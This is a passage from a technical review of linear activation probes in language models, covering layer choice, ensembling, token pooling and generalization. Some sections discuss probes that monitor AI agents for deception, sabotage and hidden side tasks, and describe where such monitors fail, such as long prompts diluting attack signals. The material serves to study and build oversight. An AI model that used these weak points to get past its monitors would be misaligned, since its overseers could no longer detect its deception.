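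They suggest that the early layers represent a feature like "close association", which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". This feature correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. Later layers give more weight to a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both.

A small model makes the consequences concrete. Suppose that a layer represents truth with strength a along θₜ and close association with strength b along a perpendicular direction θ_c, both of length one. The differences of means for the two datasets are

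$$w_{\text{plain}} = 2(a\,\theta_t + b\,\theta_c), \qquad w_{\text{negated}} = 2(a\,\theta_t - b\,\theta_c)$$

and the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\phi = \frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

This is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when the two features are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. So two fixed features whose strengths change with depth are enough to produce the whole rotation. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and centring each dataset on its own average, gives these invented but typical accuracies for difference of means:

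| Layer | a | b | Angle | Plain probe on plain statements | Plain probe on negations | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0.2 | 1 | 157° | 97.9% | 3.0% | 65.5% |
| middle | 1 | 1 | 90° | 99.8% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| later | 1 | 0.3 | 33° | 98.2% | 95.9% | 97.7% |

A builder who trained and tested only on plain statements would see excellent accuracy at all three depths and would pick the middle layer, where the probe is at chance on negations. The early probe gets nearly all negations backwards.

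Training on both kinds of statement cancels the association feature, which makes the middle layer usable. It helps little at the early layer, which has little information about truth. Diverse training data and a later layer can therefore partly substitute for each other, so a builder with only one narrow dataset has more reason to read from a later layer.

In Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for city statements and their negations are at right angles at layer 12, only three layers before the layer they used for their probes. Adding negated city statements to the training data still improved the probes at that later layer, mainly on negated Spanish translations, so some of the misalignment probably remained there. The alignment between a dataset and its negation clearly depends on the layer, although Marks and Tegmark describe their visual results as insensitive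 to the choice of layer across a wide middle range. Their description may still be true of how well true and false statements separate within one dataset.

The evidence for the rotation comes from plots of one model, and each plot shows only the two directions with the most variance, so a weak truth feature could be present in the early layers without being visible. In other models, the stages may fall at different depths, or some may not occur. True and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" in LLaMA-2-13B, but along a common direction in the 70B model.

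A builder who has two datasets on the same property can easily check whether their probe directions agree at each layer by computing the difference of means on each dataset and taking the cosine between the two. A clearly negative cosine means that a probe trained on one dataset will tend to reverse the labels on the other. A cosine near zero is harder to interpret, because noise in small samples also pushes it towards zero.

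### The best layer depends on the estimator

In their study of conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues swept the layers of Llama-3.1-8B separately for three estimators. The peaks were far apart:

| Estimator | Best layer (of 32) | Relative depth | Balanced accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 44% | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 63% | 0.92 |
| LDA | 26 | 81% | 0.97 |

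These scores are peaks, so they limit the gap that a comparison at either layer could find. At layer 26, LDA scores 0.97 and difference of means at most 0.81, so the gap is at least 0.16. At layer 14, difference of means scores 0.81 and LDA at most 0.97, so the gap is at most 0.16. LDA scores well above difference of means when each is read at its best layer, but a study that fixed one layer in advance could correctly report a much smaller or larger advantage.

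LDA may peak late because late activations vary a lot along a few directions that have little to do with the label. LDA discounts these directions, but difference of means does not. The paper's plots fit this explanation, because the difference-of-means direction at its own best layer still overlaps with the largest remaining source of variation, while the other two directions do not. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. The difference-of-means and LDA directions were clearly different, with an absolute cosine of 0.022 averaged over layers, barely more than the roughly 0.012 expected of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

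A fair comparison chooses a layer for each estimator and also plots each estimator's performance at every layer. If one curve is flat and the other has a narrow peak, the estimator with the flat curve may be the better choice even if its maximum is slightly lower, because choosing the wrong layer reduces its performance less.

### The best layer depends on the criterion

In the toy example above, one layer is best on familiar data and another on negations, but real data can be messier. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tried to predict how well language learners write, on the European scale from A1 to C2, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. They fitted five kinds of probe, three of them linear, at every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a text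 into a single vector.

The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes an error by the square of its size. When training and test essays came from the same mix of collections, middle layers were consistently best. When a whole collection was held out, performance fell everywhere and scores varied erratically from layer to layer, as did the best model and the best type of probe.

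Averaged over all models and probe types, the results were:

| Test essays | Best layer | Average layer |
|---|---|---|
| same collections as training | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| a new collection | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Choosing the best layer improved scores by about the same amount in both rows, but on new collections it often determined whether the probe beat a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length. That baseline scored 0.336 on new collections. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a linear regression probe scored 0.404 at its best layer and 0.323 at the average layer. The 0.404 is optimistic because the layer was chosen by its score on the held-out essays themselves. Because the curves are so unstable, a layer chosen on one new collection may well be a poor choice for the next.

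In the same model, linear regression probes got worse after about layer 25, where they captured almost nothing on new collections. A small neural network performed better in those layers. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the model's representation of proficiency changes from linear to nonlinear there. The late layers could also just be harder for their linear regression to fit. Either way, a builder who wants a linear probe has a reason to choose an earlier layer.

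Steering requires a layer where a change still affects the output. An edit works only through later layers, so once the model has copied the relevant information from the full stop to later tokens, changing the activation at the full stop has no effect, even if a probe can still read truth there clearly. Marks and Tegmark therefore chose layer 15, the last layer at which replacing the activation at the end of the statement still affected the output. This gave them the most processed activation that was still causally relevant.

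Steering layers therefore tend to come earlier than reading layers, as Bajwa and Poesio also found. In the study of conflicting instructions, steering along a direction at layer 12, before all three reading peaks, raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer over the user from 0.132 to 0.530. That direction was an average of four logistic regression probes, one for each type of conflict, so the choice of layer was not the only reason it worked. The result doesn't show that later layers would have failed.

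### Combining layers

A builder can avoid picking one layer by averaging the outputs of several probes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this to detect deception and sabotage by AI agents. They trained a separate logistic regression probe at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and averaged the predicted probabilities:

$$\bar s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\sigma\big(w_\ell\cdot x_\ell+b_\ell\big), \qquad \mathcal L=\{\ell:\ \text{training loss}<0.6\}$$

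Here σ is the logistic function and x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. In most tests the model was given its answer to a follow-up question, and the score was the difference between this average for the lying answer and for the truthful one.

The cut-off removes only layers where the probe has barely learned anything, because always guessing 50% gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the final probes, the highest loss at any layer was 0.51, so the cut-off removed none. The cut-off also depends on having plenty of data. Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 153,000 training examples, far more than the number of entries in an activation. With a few hundred examples, a lightly penalized probe can reach a training loss near zero at every layer, including useless ones, so validation loss is the better measure in that case.

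Averaging helps to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. If k probes separate the classes equally well and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the separation of their average score, measured in standard deviations, grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If six probes each have an AUROC of 0.92, their average reaches 0.97 when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, but only 0.94 when ρ = 0.8. Errors at neighbouring layers are likely to be highly correlated, so there is good reason to space the layers widely.

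Averaging in a bad layer can also lower the AUROC. If the same probe is averaged with one that has an AUROC of 0.5, the result falls to 0.84 when their errors are independent and 0.77 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, a classifier fitted to both scores would do better than either probe, because it could subtract the useless score to cancel the shared noise. The second sensor in Haufe and colleagues' example cancels the heartbeat in the same way. But the classifier needs data to learn the weights, and the cancellation fails if the noise is different in new data.

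The largest reported gains from combining layers come from *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, which covers 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. It finds that single-layer probes are fragile and that the best layer varies across models and tasks. Combining layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on a test in which models under pressure misreport what they know.

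AUROC can't exceed 1, so the 78% relative improvement is possible only from a starting point of 0.56 or less. The single-layer probe in that comparison was therefore close to chance or worse. If a well-chosen layer already gives an AUROC of 0.95, an ensemble can improve it by at most about 5%.

Averaging across layers may also leave information unused. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs at detecting sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents pursue a hidden side goal. The differences were largest on Kimi K3, where averaged linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, averaged small neural networks scored 0.94, and two probes that process the layers jointly scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 of one another.

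The joint probes read many tokens, while the averaged ones read only one, so the gap on Kimi K3 isn't all due to the layers. The linear probes were probably also undertrained. Their validation loss was still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, from 0.44 to 0.34 over the last step of the search. Every design in this comparison reads six layers, so the comparison can't show how much any of them gains over the best single layer.

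Joint probes are larger than linear probes but still tiny compared with the models they monitor. For Kimi K3, the six linear probes have 43,014 parameters in total, and the two joint designs have 5.5 million and 8.1 million. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) goes further and treats the full layer-by-token grid of activations like an image, feeding it to a vision transformer to detect hallucinations.

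An averaged linear ensemble takes little compute to run, since it needs six dot products instead of one. The extra work is mostly in preparation, because the builder has to store six times as many activations and fit six probes. If the model only reads a text and doesn't generate any, computation can stop at 30% depth when the probe is there, while an ensemble that reaches 90% needs nearly the whole model. An ensemble also has a separate direction at each layer, so anyone who wants to steer with it must still decide where to intervene.

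## Choosing the tokens to read

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so two texts that share their first 50 tokens have identical activations at token 50 in every layer, however differently they continue. Any probe that reads token 50 therefore gives both texts the same score, whichever estimator, penalty or layer it uses.

The last token isn't necessarily the best one to read. Later tokens can draw on more text, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which probes models that make forecasts, points out that each activation holds only a compressed and filtered version of what came before.

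### Finding the information by patching

Marks and Tegmark looked for the informative tokens with the patching experiment described earlier, in which they pasted activations from a prompt about Toronto into a run on the Chicago statement. Both prompts began with two labelled examples, "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (TRUE) and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" (FALSE), and ended with "This statement is:".

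They did this separately for each token and layer, recording log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the model's next word each time. If this difference rises a lot, the replaced activation carried information that the model uses to classify the statement as true or false.

Replacing activations over the city's name had a large effect, probably because they encode which city it is. Replacing activations at the end of the prompt, which already encode the answer, also had a large effect. The remaining effect came from the statement's last word and its full stop. At those tokens the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet reached "This statement is:", so Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the activations there encode whether the statement is true.

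They read the activations at the full stop because those at the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether they were true or false. The vector at the last word of these statements starts out as the vector for "China", whereas the vector at the full stop starts out the same in every statement.

In this dataset, the country didn't predict the label, because Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in true statements. Without this balancing, most statements ending in "China" might be true, and a probe on the last word could learn to detect the country instead of truth.

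The full stop is not always the right token to read either. The two smaller LLaMA-2 models stored information about the whole statement there. The 70B model did so for city statements but not for Spanish translations. A builder who can run the patching experiment should repeat it for each model and kind of text. The experiment requires pairs of prompts that line up token by token and a question the model can answer.

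### What each position can reflect

The best position also depends on what the probe should predict. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) predicted whether a model's answer to a question was correct. They let the models answer freely, so a reply might read "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". Here "Hartford" is the exact answer, the part that determines whether the reply is correct.

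They fitted linear probes at several positions and chose the layer for each position on validation data. These are the AUROCs on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender bias (Winobias) and maths problems:

| Token read | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, bias | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, bias | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
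| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of the reply | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

A probe at the end of the question reads activations from before the reply, so it can only predict whether the model tends to get such questions right. If the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gives both replies the same score. Such a probe is still useful for deciding whether to pass a question to a stronger model before generating anything.

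The exact answer did best in all six columns, beating the next-best position by 0.02 to 0.18. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again near the end of the reply, though not as high. The models are old and small by current standards, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to newer ones.

Reading the exact answer also requires finding it. Orgad and colleagues had an instruction-tuned model extract the answer from each reply, which takes another model call. Many properties don't correspond to a single token. A manipulative essay, for example, may not contain any one word that makes it manipulative.

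Chat templates also add tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Like a full stop, a template token is the same in every conversation, so any difference in its activation between two conversations must come through attention. With the template applied, the "last prompt token" is usually one of these markers. It comes just before the reply, so its activation may reflect what the model is about to write as well as what the user asked. Reports should therefore state exactly which token the probe reads. The linear probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, read the token before the end-of-turn marker.

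A builder can also add text to create a position to read. To monitor AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They filled in the agent's reply, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and took the difference between the two probe scores. This removes any effect of the transcript that adds equally to both scores.

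The added question comes after the whole transcript, so its activations can reflect everything the agent did. However, the model must process the extra text twice for each check, and the result depends on the wording. In one set of long tasks, general questions gave false positives, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about "a hidden side task". People running a monitor may not know in advance what to ask about.

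Adding a question to the prompt can also change what the probe is meant to measure. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* points out that asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is. Applying the probe to the prompt without the question avoids this problem.

Reading every token of the reply avoids having to pick one. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared several token choices for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. The last response token did about as well as the average of all response tokens on familiar data but was less robust on new data. It was no more robust than a randomly chosen response token, which is evidence against treating the end of a reply as a reliable summary.

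### Rules for combining tokens

Let sₜ = w·xₜ + b be the probe's score at token t in a text of n tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares six ways to turn these into one score:

| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{i+T-1} s_t$ |
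| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t \propto e^{s_t/\phi}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot x_t)$, where $\alpha_t \propto e^{q\cdot x_t}$ |

In the last two rows, the weights αₜ add up to one. The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the temperature φ controls how much more. A very high temperature gives the mean, and a temperature near zero gives the maximum.

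The attention rule learns two directions. The vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines what that token contributes to the score. In one example from the high-stakes study, the word "jammer" had a high score along v, but q gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the text as low-stakes. Steering with an attention probe therefore requires choosing between the two directions. Bajwa and Poesio used v.

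For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Bajwa and Poesio prefer the second method because the separate scores show which tokens raised the average. They credit this method to a 2025 deception study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

The two versions can still give different directions if the builder fits them differently. Fitting the probe to one average activation per text gives every text equal weight. Fitting it to every token separately, with each token taking its text's label, gives longer texts more weight and labels many uninformative tokens as positive.

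The order also matters at scoring time if the rule is the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance content in text, first takes the maximum of each signal across tokens, so the resulting vector may not match the activation at any token. This method worked best on the social and governance tasks, while the last token worked best on the environmental one. The study suggests that the maximum helps when a text contains only a few strong signals.

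### Dilution, length and outliers

No rule is best for every text. For example, suppose a text has 200 tokens, and each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In positive texts, five tokens score 4 higher on average.

The mean rises by 5 × 4/200 = 0.1, and its standard deviation is 1/√200 ≈ 0.071. The classes are therefore 1.41 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.84. The maximum averages about 2.7 in texts without the signal and 5.2 in texts with it, so the classes hardly overlap and the AUROC is about 0.999.

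Now add uninformative tokens while keeping the five informative ones. The last column uses a threshold that gives the maximum a 1% false positive rate on 200-token texts:

| Tokens | AUROC of the mean | Average maximum without the signal | AUROC of the maximum | False positive rate of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 0.999 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 0.54 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 63% |

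The mean dilutes the signal as the text gets longer, so a fixed threshold misses more positives. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on 200-token texts catches 18% of positives at that length and practically none at 2,000 tokens. The maximum still ranks texts of equal length well, but each extra token is another chance for noise to exceed the threshold, so longer texts produce more false positives.

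Using the maximum token score can also make text length a confound. Suppose the probe direction is useless, but positive texts have 2,000 tokens and negative texts have 200. When one positive text is compared with one negative text, the highest of the 2,200 scores is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the positive text 2,000/2,200 of the time. The maximum then has an AUROC of 0.91, while the mean stays at 0.5. A builder who uses the maximum should match the lengths of the two classes or test on texts of similar length.

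A single odd token can also distort the maximum. If one in ten of the 200-token negatives contains an unrelated token that scores 8, the maximum's AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.90, while the mean's falls only from 0.84 to 0.83. Real texts contain such tokens. In the high-stakes study, a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit triggered the attention probe until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

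If the signal is spread thinly over the text, the mean is much better than the maximum. When all 200 tokens score 0.3 higher in positive texts, the mean has an AUROC of 0.999 and the maximum only about 0.71.

The example favours the mean by assuming that noise is independent across tokens. Noise in neighbouring tokens is rarely independent, and averaging over tokens, like averaging over layers, does not cancel shared errors. With a correlation of 0.05 between the noise at every pair of tokens, the mean's AUROC in the original example drops from 0.84 to 0.62, while the maximum's AUROC barely changes.

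A rolling mean averages the probe's scores over a window of adjacent tokens, which is a compromise between reading single tokens and averaging the whole text. Suppose token scores usually average 0, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and five adjacent informative tokens average 4. A ten-token window containing all five averages 2, which is 6.3 standard deviations above the usual value for a window of that length. A 40-token window averages only 0.5, or 3.2 standard deviations above its usual value. The window works best when it is about as long as the passage that carries the signal, and a builder can estimate that length from token-by-token scores on validation examples.

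### Comparisons on monitoring tasks

The high-stakes study compared all six rules on Llama-3.3-70B. It trained the probes on synthetic requests and tested them on conversations from other sources, including medical dialogues and attempts to elicit harmful replies. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the rolling maximum came close to the best rules on only one medical dataset.

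The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often takes the whole conversation, which fits a signal spread thinly across tokens. On the medical dataset, particular words may be enough. The comparison may slightly favour the mean probe, because the researchers chose the layer by cross-validation with an early probe design and report the layer curve for the mean probe. The mean probe also did better with small training sets than the attention and softmax probes, which needed a certain amount of data to perform at their best.

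Attention does not entirely prevent dilution. The researchers found that a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona followed by a request for instructions on harassing people in the street could get a lower score than the harmful request alone.

Dilution was far more severe for Kramár and colleagues, whose cyber-attack monitor has to handle very long prompts. They trained most of their probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they hid attack requests before, after or among code repositories. Their long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

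Some of their probes use one pooling rule for training and another for scoring. To build one of these, they train a linear probe with the mean and then, at test time, compute an exponential moving average of the token scores:

$$m_t = \tfrac12 s_t + \tfrac12 m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0=0$$

The score for the prompt is the largest mₜ. Other designs give the attention rule several pairs of directions, called heads, and then either add up each head's maximum or apply attention within windows of ten tokens. They produced these error rates on long prompts:

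| Training rule | Scoring rule | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| mean | maximum of moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| attention | attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| attention | maximum per head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| maximum per head | maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| attention in windows, then maximum | same | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same training method, so nearly all the difference between them comes from scoring. The moving average catches almost every long attack but flags far more benign prompts. Its false positive rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security was 75%, compared with 8% for the mean, so length alone doesn't explain its false alarms.

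The attention probe missed most long attacks because its weights must add up to one. For five relevant tokens to get half of the total weight in a 200-token prompt, each needs 39 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each needs about 180,000 times the weight, and training on short prompts doesn't teach the probe to make such a sharp distinction.

These error rates depend on thresholds that Kramár and colleagues set without using long prompts, so they reflect both poor ranking and badly placed thresholds. A separate threshold for long prompts might recover some of the attacks that the mean missed. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of attacks and flagging 1.2% of benign prompts, but training on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

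When the training and test data came from the same source, the choice of pooling method mattered much less. On nine public datasets, ordinary attention had a median AUROC of 0.983, the designs based on maxima or windows scored between 0.970 and 0.979, and logistic regression scored 0.951. The attention probes also contain a small neural network, so their lead over logistic regression isn't due only to pooling.

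### Fitting at one token and scoring at others

Changing the rule between training and testing is riskier if the builder fitted the direction at a single position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted directions at the last token, then scored held-out texts by the last token, the mean or the maximum. The maximum did worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness.

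This doesn't show that the maximum is a bad rule for truthfulness, because activations at earlier tokens have different class averages and spread, so a direction fitted at the last token may separate the classes poorly there. Fitting a direction on all tokens would resolve this, but the researchers did not try it. They did try directions computed from each text's average activation, scoring texts by the maximum, and these never beat reading the last token.

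A direction fitted at one token can sometimes work at others. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* fitted its directions mostly on two-choice questions, reading only the answer token, "(A)" or "(B)". The researchers balanced how often each letter was the positive answer so that the letter itself would not shape the direction. They then scored whole prompts by averaging over all tokens. The probe they chose distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions. They didn't report how the same direction performs at the last token, so it's unclear whether averaging was the best choice.

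Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report both readings for one direction. They computed it as a difference of means at the last token of 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then scored the last token of real user requests and of prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

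The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but in Nemotron 49B it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in all later ones. Activations in the earliest layers mostly reflect surface features, so the probe may have detected how the prompts ended. In the other five models, the last token's activations separated the two kinds of prompt at some later layers, although the AUROC fell below chance at several layers in the Olmo models.

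When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, Nemotron's middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt. Someone who read only the last token would have wrongly concluded that those layers contain nothing that distinguishes the prompts.

A score averaged over all tokens can pick up differences in format, length or topic between user requests and benchmark prompts. Before interpreting the score as evaluation awareness, a builder would need to test it on user requests and benchmark prompts with the same format and topic.

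## Testing the probe on new kinds of data

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark claimed that difference-of-means probes generalize to new kinds of data better than other probes. They weakened the claim in the version published in 2024, and later comparisons have had mixed results. The choice of training data often affects generalization more than the estimator does.

### How the claim changed

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Marks and Tegmark wrote that difference of means "generalizes better" than other probes, and they used the same words in a NeurIPS workshop abstract that year. They made a weaker claim in the preprint's results section, where they reported that difference of means generalized slightly better than the alternatives on average.

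In their main experiments, which used LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on one dataset, or on two combined, and tested it on the others. The test sets included statements about cities, Spanish translations and number comparisons, versions of these statements with "not" added, and more varied claims from earlier studies. They compared difference of means with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that looks for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart.

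With all three methods, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled over 92% of the Spanish translations correctly, so no method could have outperformed the others by much on this test.

For the published version, Marks and Tegmark used three sizes of LLaMA-2, and the lead disappeared:

| | 2023 preprint | 2024 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters |
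| Difference of means on new datasets | slightly better on average | about equal at 13B and 70B, worse at 7B |
| From number comparisons to Spanish translations | over 92% with every method | over 95% with every method at 13B and 70B |
| Claim in the abstract | generalizes better | generalizes as well |

The original claim therefore rested on two models of the same size. Even at 70B, difference of means did poorly when trained on city statements and their negations, though it did well when trained on number comparisons in both directions. Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they could not explain.

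The accuracies in these experiments may also be higher than a monitor could achieve. The experiments centre the data and fit no intercept, so the threshold is right only if someone knows the average activation of the new data and if true and false statements are about equally common in it. A monitor that processes one text at a time can't rely on either condition. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether the direction transfers, but a weak test of whether the threshold does.

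### Training on statements and their opposites

Probes trained on city statements did badly on the negated versions, and Marks and Tegmark offer three possible reasons. The model might have no truth direction, only features such as the association between a city and its country. It might represent the truth of each type of statement separately. Or it might have a truth direction along with other features whose correlation with truth changes from dataset to dataset. They favoured the last explanation, which they call misalignment from correlational inconsistency.

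If they are right, a builder can cancel the misleading features by adding statements in which the correlation is reversed. Take the earlier example, where a layer represents truth with strength a along θₜ and close association with strength b along θ_c. Suppose a share p of the training statements is plain and the rest are negated, with true and false statements balanced in both groups. The difference of means is then

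$$w = 2a\,\theta_t + 2(2p-1)\,b\,\theta_c$$

The association term disappears when the dataset has equal numbers of plain and negated statements. If 80% of the statements are plain, 60% of the term remains, so adding a few negated examples to a large dataset is not enough to remove it. Marks and Tegmark used 1,496 statements about cities and the same number of negations.

Adding opposites to the training data improved transfer. For city statements, the gain was mainly on negated Spanish translations, so the probe may just have learned to handle "not". The number comparisons are more informative, because adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" introduces no negation. It still improved accuracy on datasets with a very different structure, so the added statements must have cancelled some other feature.

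On LLaMA-2-13B, pairing statements with their negations in the training data usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse. For example, a probe trained on city statements alone did better on plain Spanish translations than one trained on city statements and their negations.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) gives a similar account of why Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negations in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. It proposes that models represent truth along two directions. True and false statements separate along the first whether or not they are negated, but along the second the separation reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two directions, so it learns a mixture of them.

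Probes still make errors on negated statements. The probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* systematically rejected correct medical statements that contained an explicit negation.

### Later comparisons of estimators

A much larger comparison from 2024 supports difference of means. It covered every combination of eight ways of computing a direction, 18 datasets and 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, for a total of about 1,500 probes. The datasets ranged from statements about cities to questions about the topic of a news article. Each probe was trained on 400 questions and read the last token.

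Probes were scored by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that dataset. The best probe, a difference of means at layer 21 trained on questions about which category a text belongs to, recovered 92.8% on average. This measure makes results look better than they are because guessing also recovers a lot. If direct training reaches 90% accuracy, a coin flip recovers 56%, and a probe that recovers 92.8% is right about 84% of the time.

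The fact that one probe did best out of 1,500 is weak evidence for its estimator, especially since changing the algorithm, the dataset or the layer made little difference to its performance. The more useful result is that LDA did better than difference of means on familiar data and worse on new data, as Marks and Tegmark's default would suggest. But the training sets were far too small to estimate the covariance of activations with 5,120 entries, so a regularized LDA might have transferred better.

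The medical study is more controlled. It paired each of 500 exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, then used a language model to rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. It trained probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. Only the style changed between the test sets, so the fall in AUROC measures the effect of style.

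| Model | Average fall, logistic regression | Average fall, difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Mean | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Most of the average difference comes from Qwen2.5-7B. On clinical notes, the hardest style, difference of means led in all four models, by 0.070 on average, even though both estimators read a layer chosen for logistic regression. The size of this lead is uncertain because the four models share the same 100 test questions and the 95% interval for a single AUROC is about 0.12 wide.

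Too little regularization is the more likely reason that logistic regression relied too much on textbook style. The study suggests that the L2 penalty was the cause, but that is unlikely because a heavier penalty turns logistic regression towards difference of means. The researchers used C = 1 without tuning it, which is a light penalty with several hundred examples. A tuned logistic probe might have closed the gap.

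Bajwa and Poesio found that neither logistic regression nor difference of means was consistently better across three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes requests, they trained on synthetic prompts and tested on real conversations. Logistic regression did best, with an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.737 for difference of means; both probes averaged over tokens. For deception, the best logistic regression probe scored 0.722 on two new datasets combined, and the best difference-of-means probe scored 0.696. For sycophancy, difference of means at the last token did best, scoring 0.879 on statements about arithmetic.

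Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers with difference of means, which should have favoured that estimator, but logistic regression still did better on two behaviours. The sycophancy result is the hardest to interpret, because the new data used the same template as the training data and differed only in subject. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim, and they did not check whether their probes were detecting that repetition.

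The deception scores depended much more on the test set than on the estimator. The training examples were true facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. In one test set, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are word-for-word identical, as in training, and only the instructions differ. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the other test set, Roleplaying, the replies differ too, and the best probe scored only 0.706. The combined scores mostly reflect performance on Roleplaying, which contains 742 of the 796 examples.

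*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression, difference of means and LDA on Llama-3.3-70B by their average AUROC when trained on one kind of truth and tested on another. Logistic regression did best, and the researchers used it at layer 33 with activations averaged over tokens. But they had first used logistic regression to narrow the layers down to five, so the other methods may have peaked at a layer the researchers had already excluded. This is plausible because LDA and logistic regression peaked six layers apart in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study.

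These comparisons mix several kinds of shift, and which estimator does better depends on how the nuisance features change. The gaps between the estimators are small enough that an untuned penalty or an unsuitable layer could reverse many of them.

### Hard negatives

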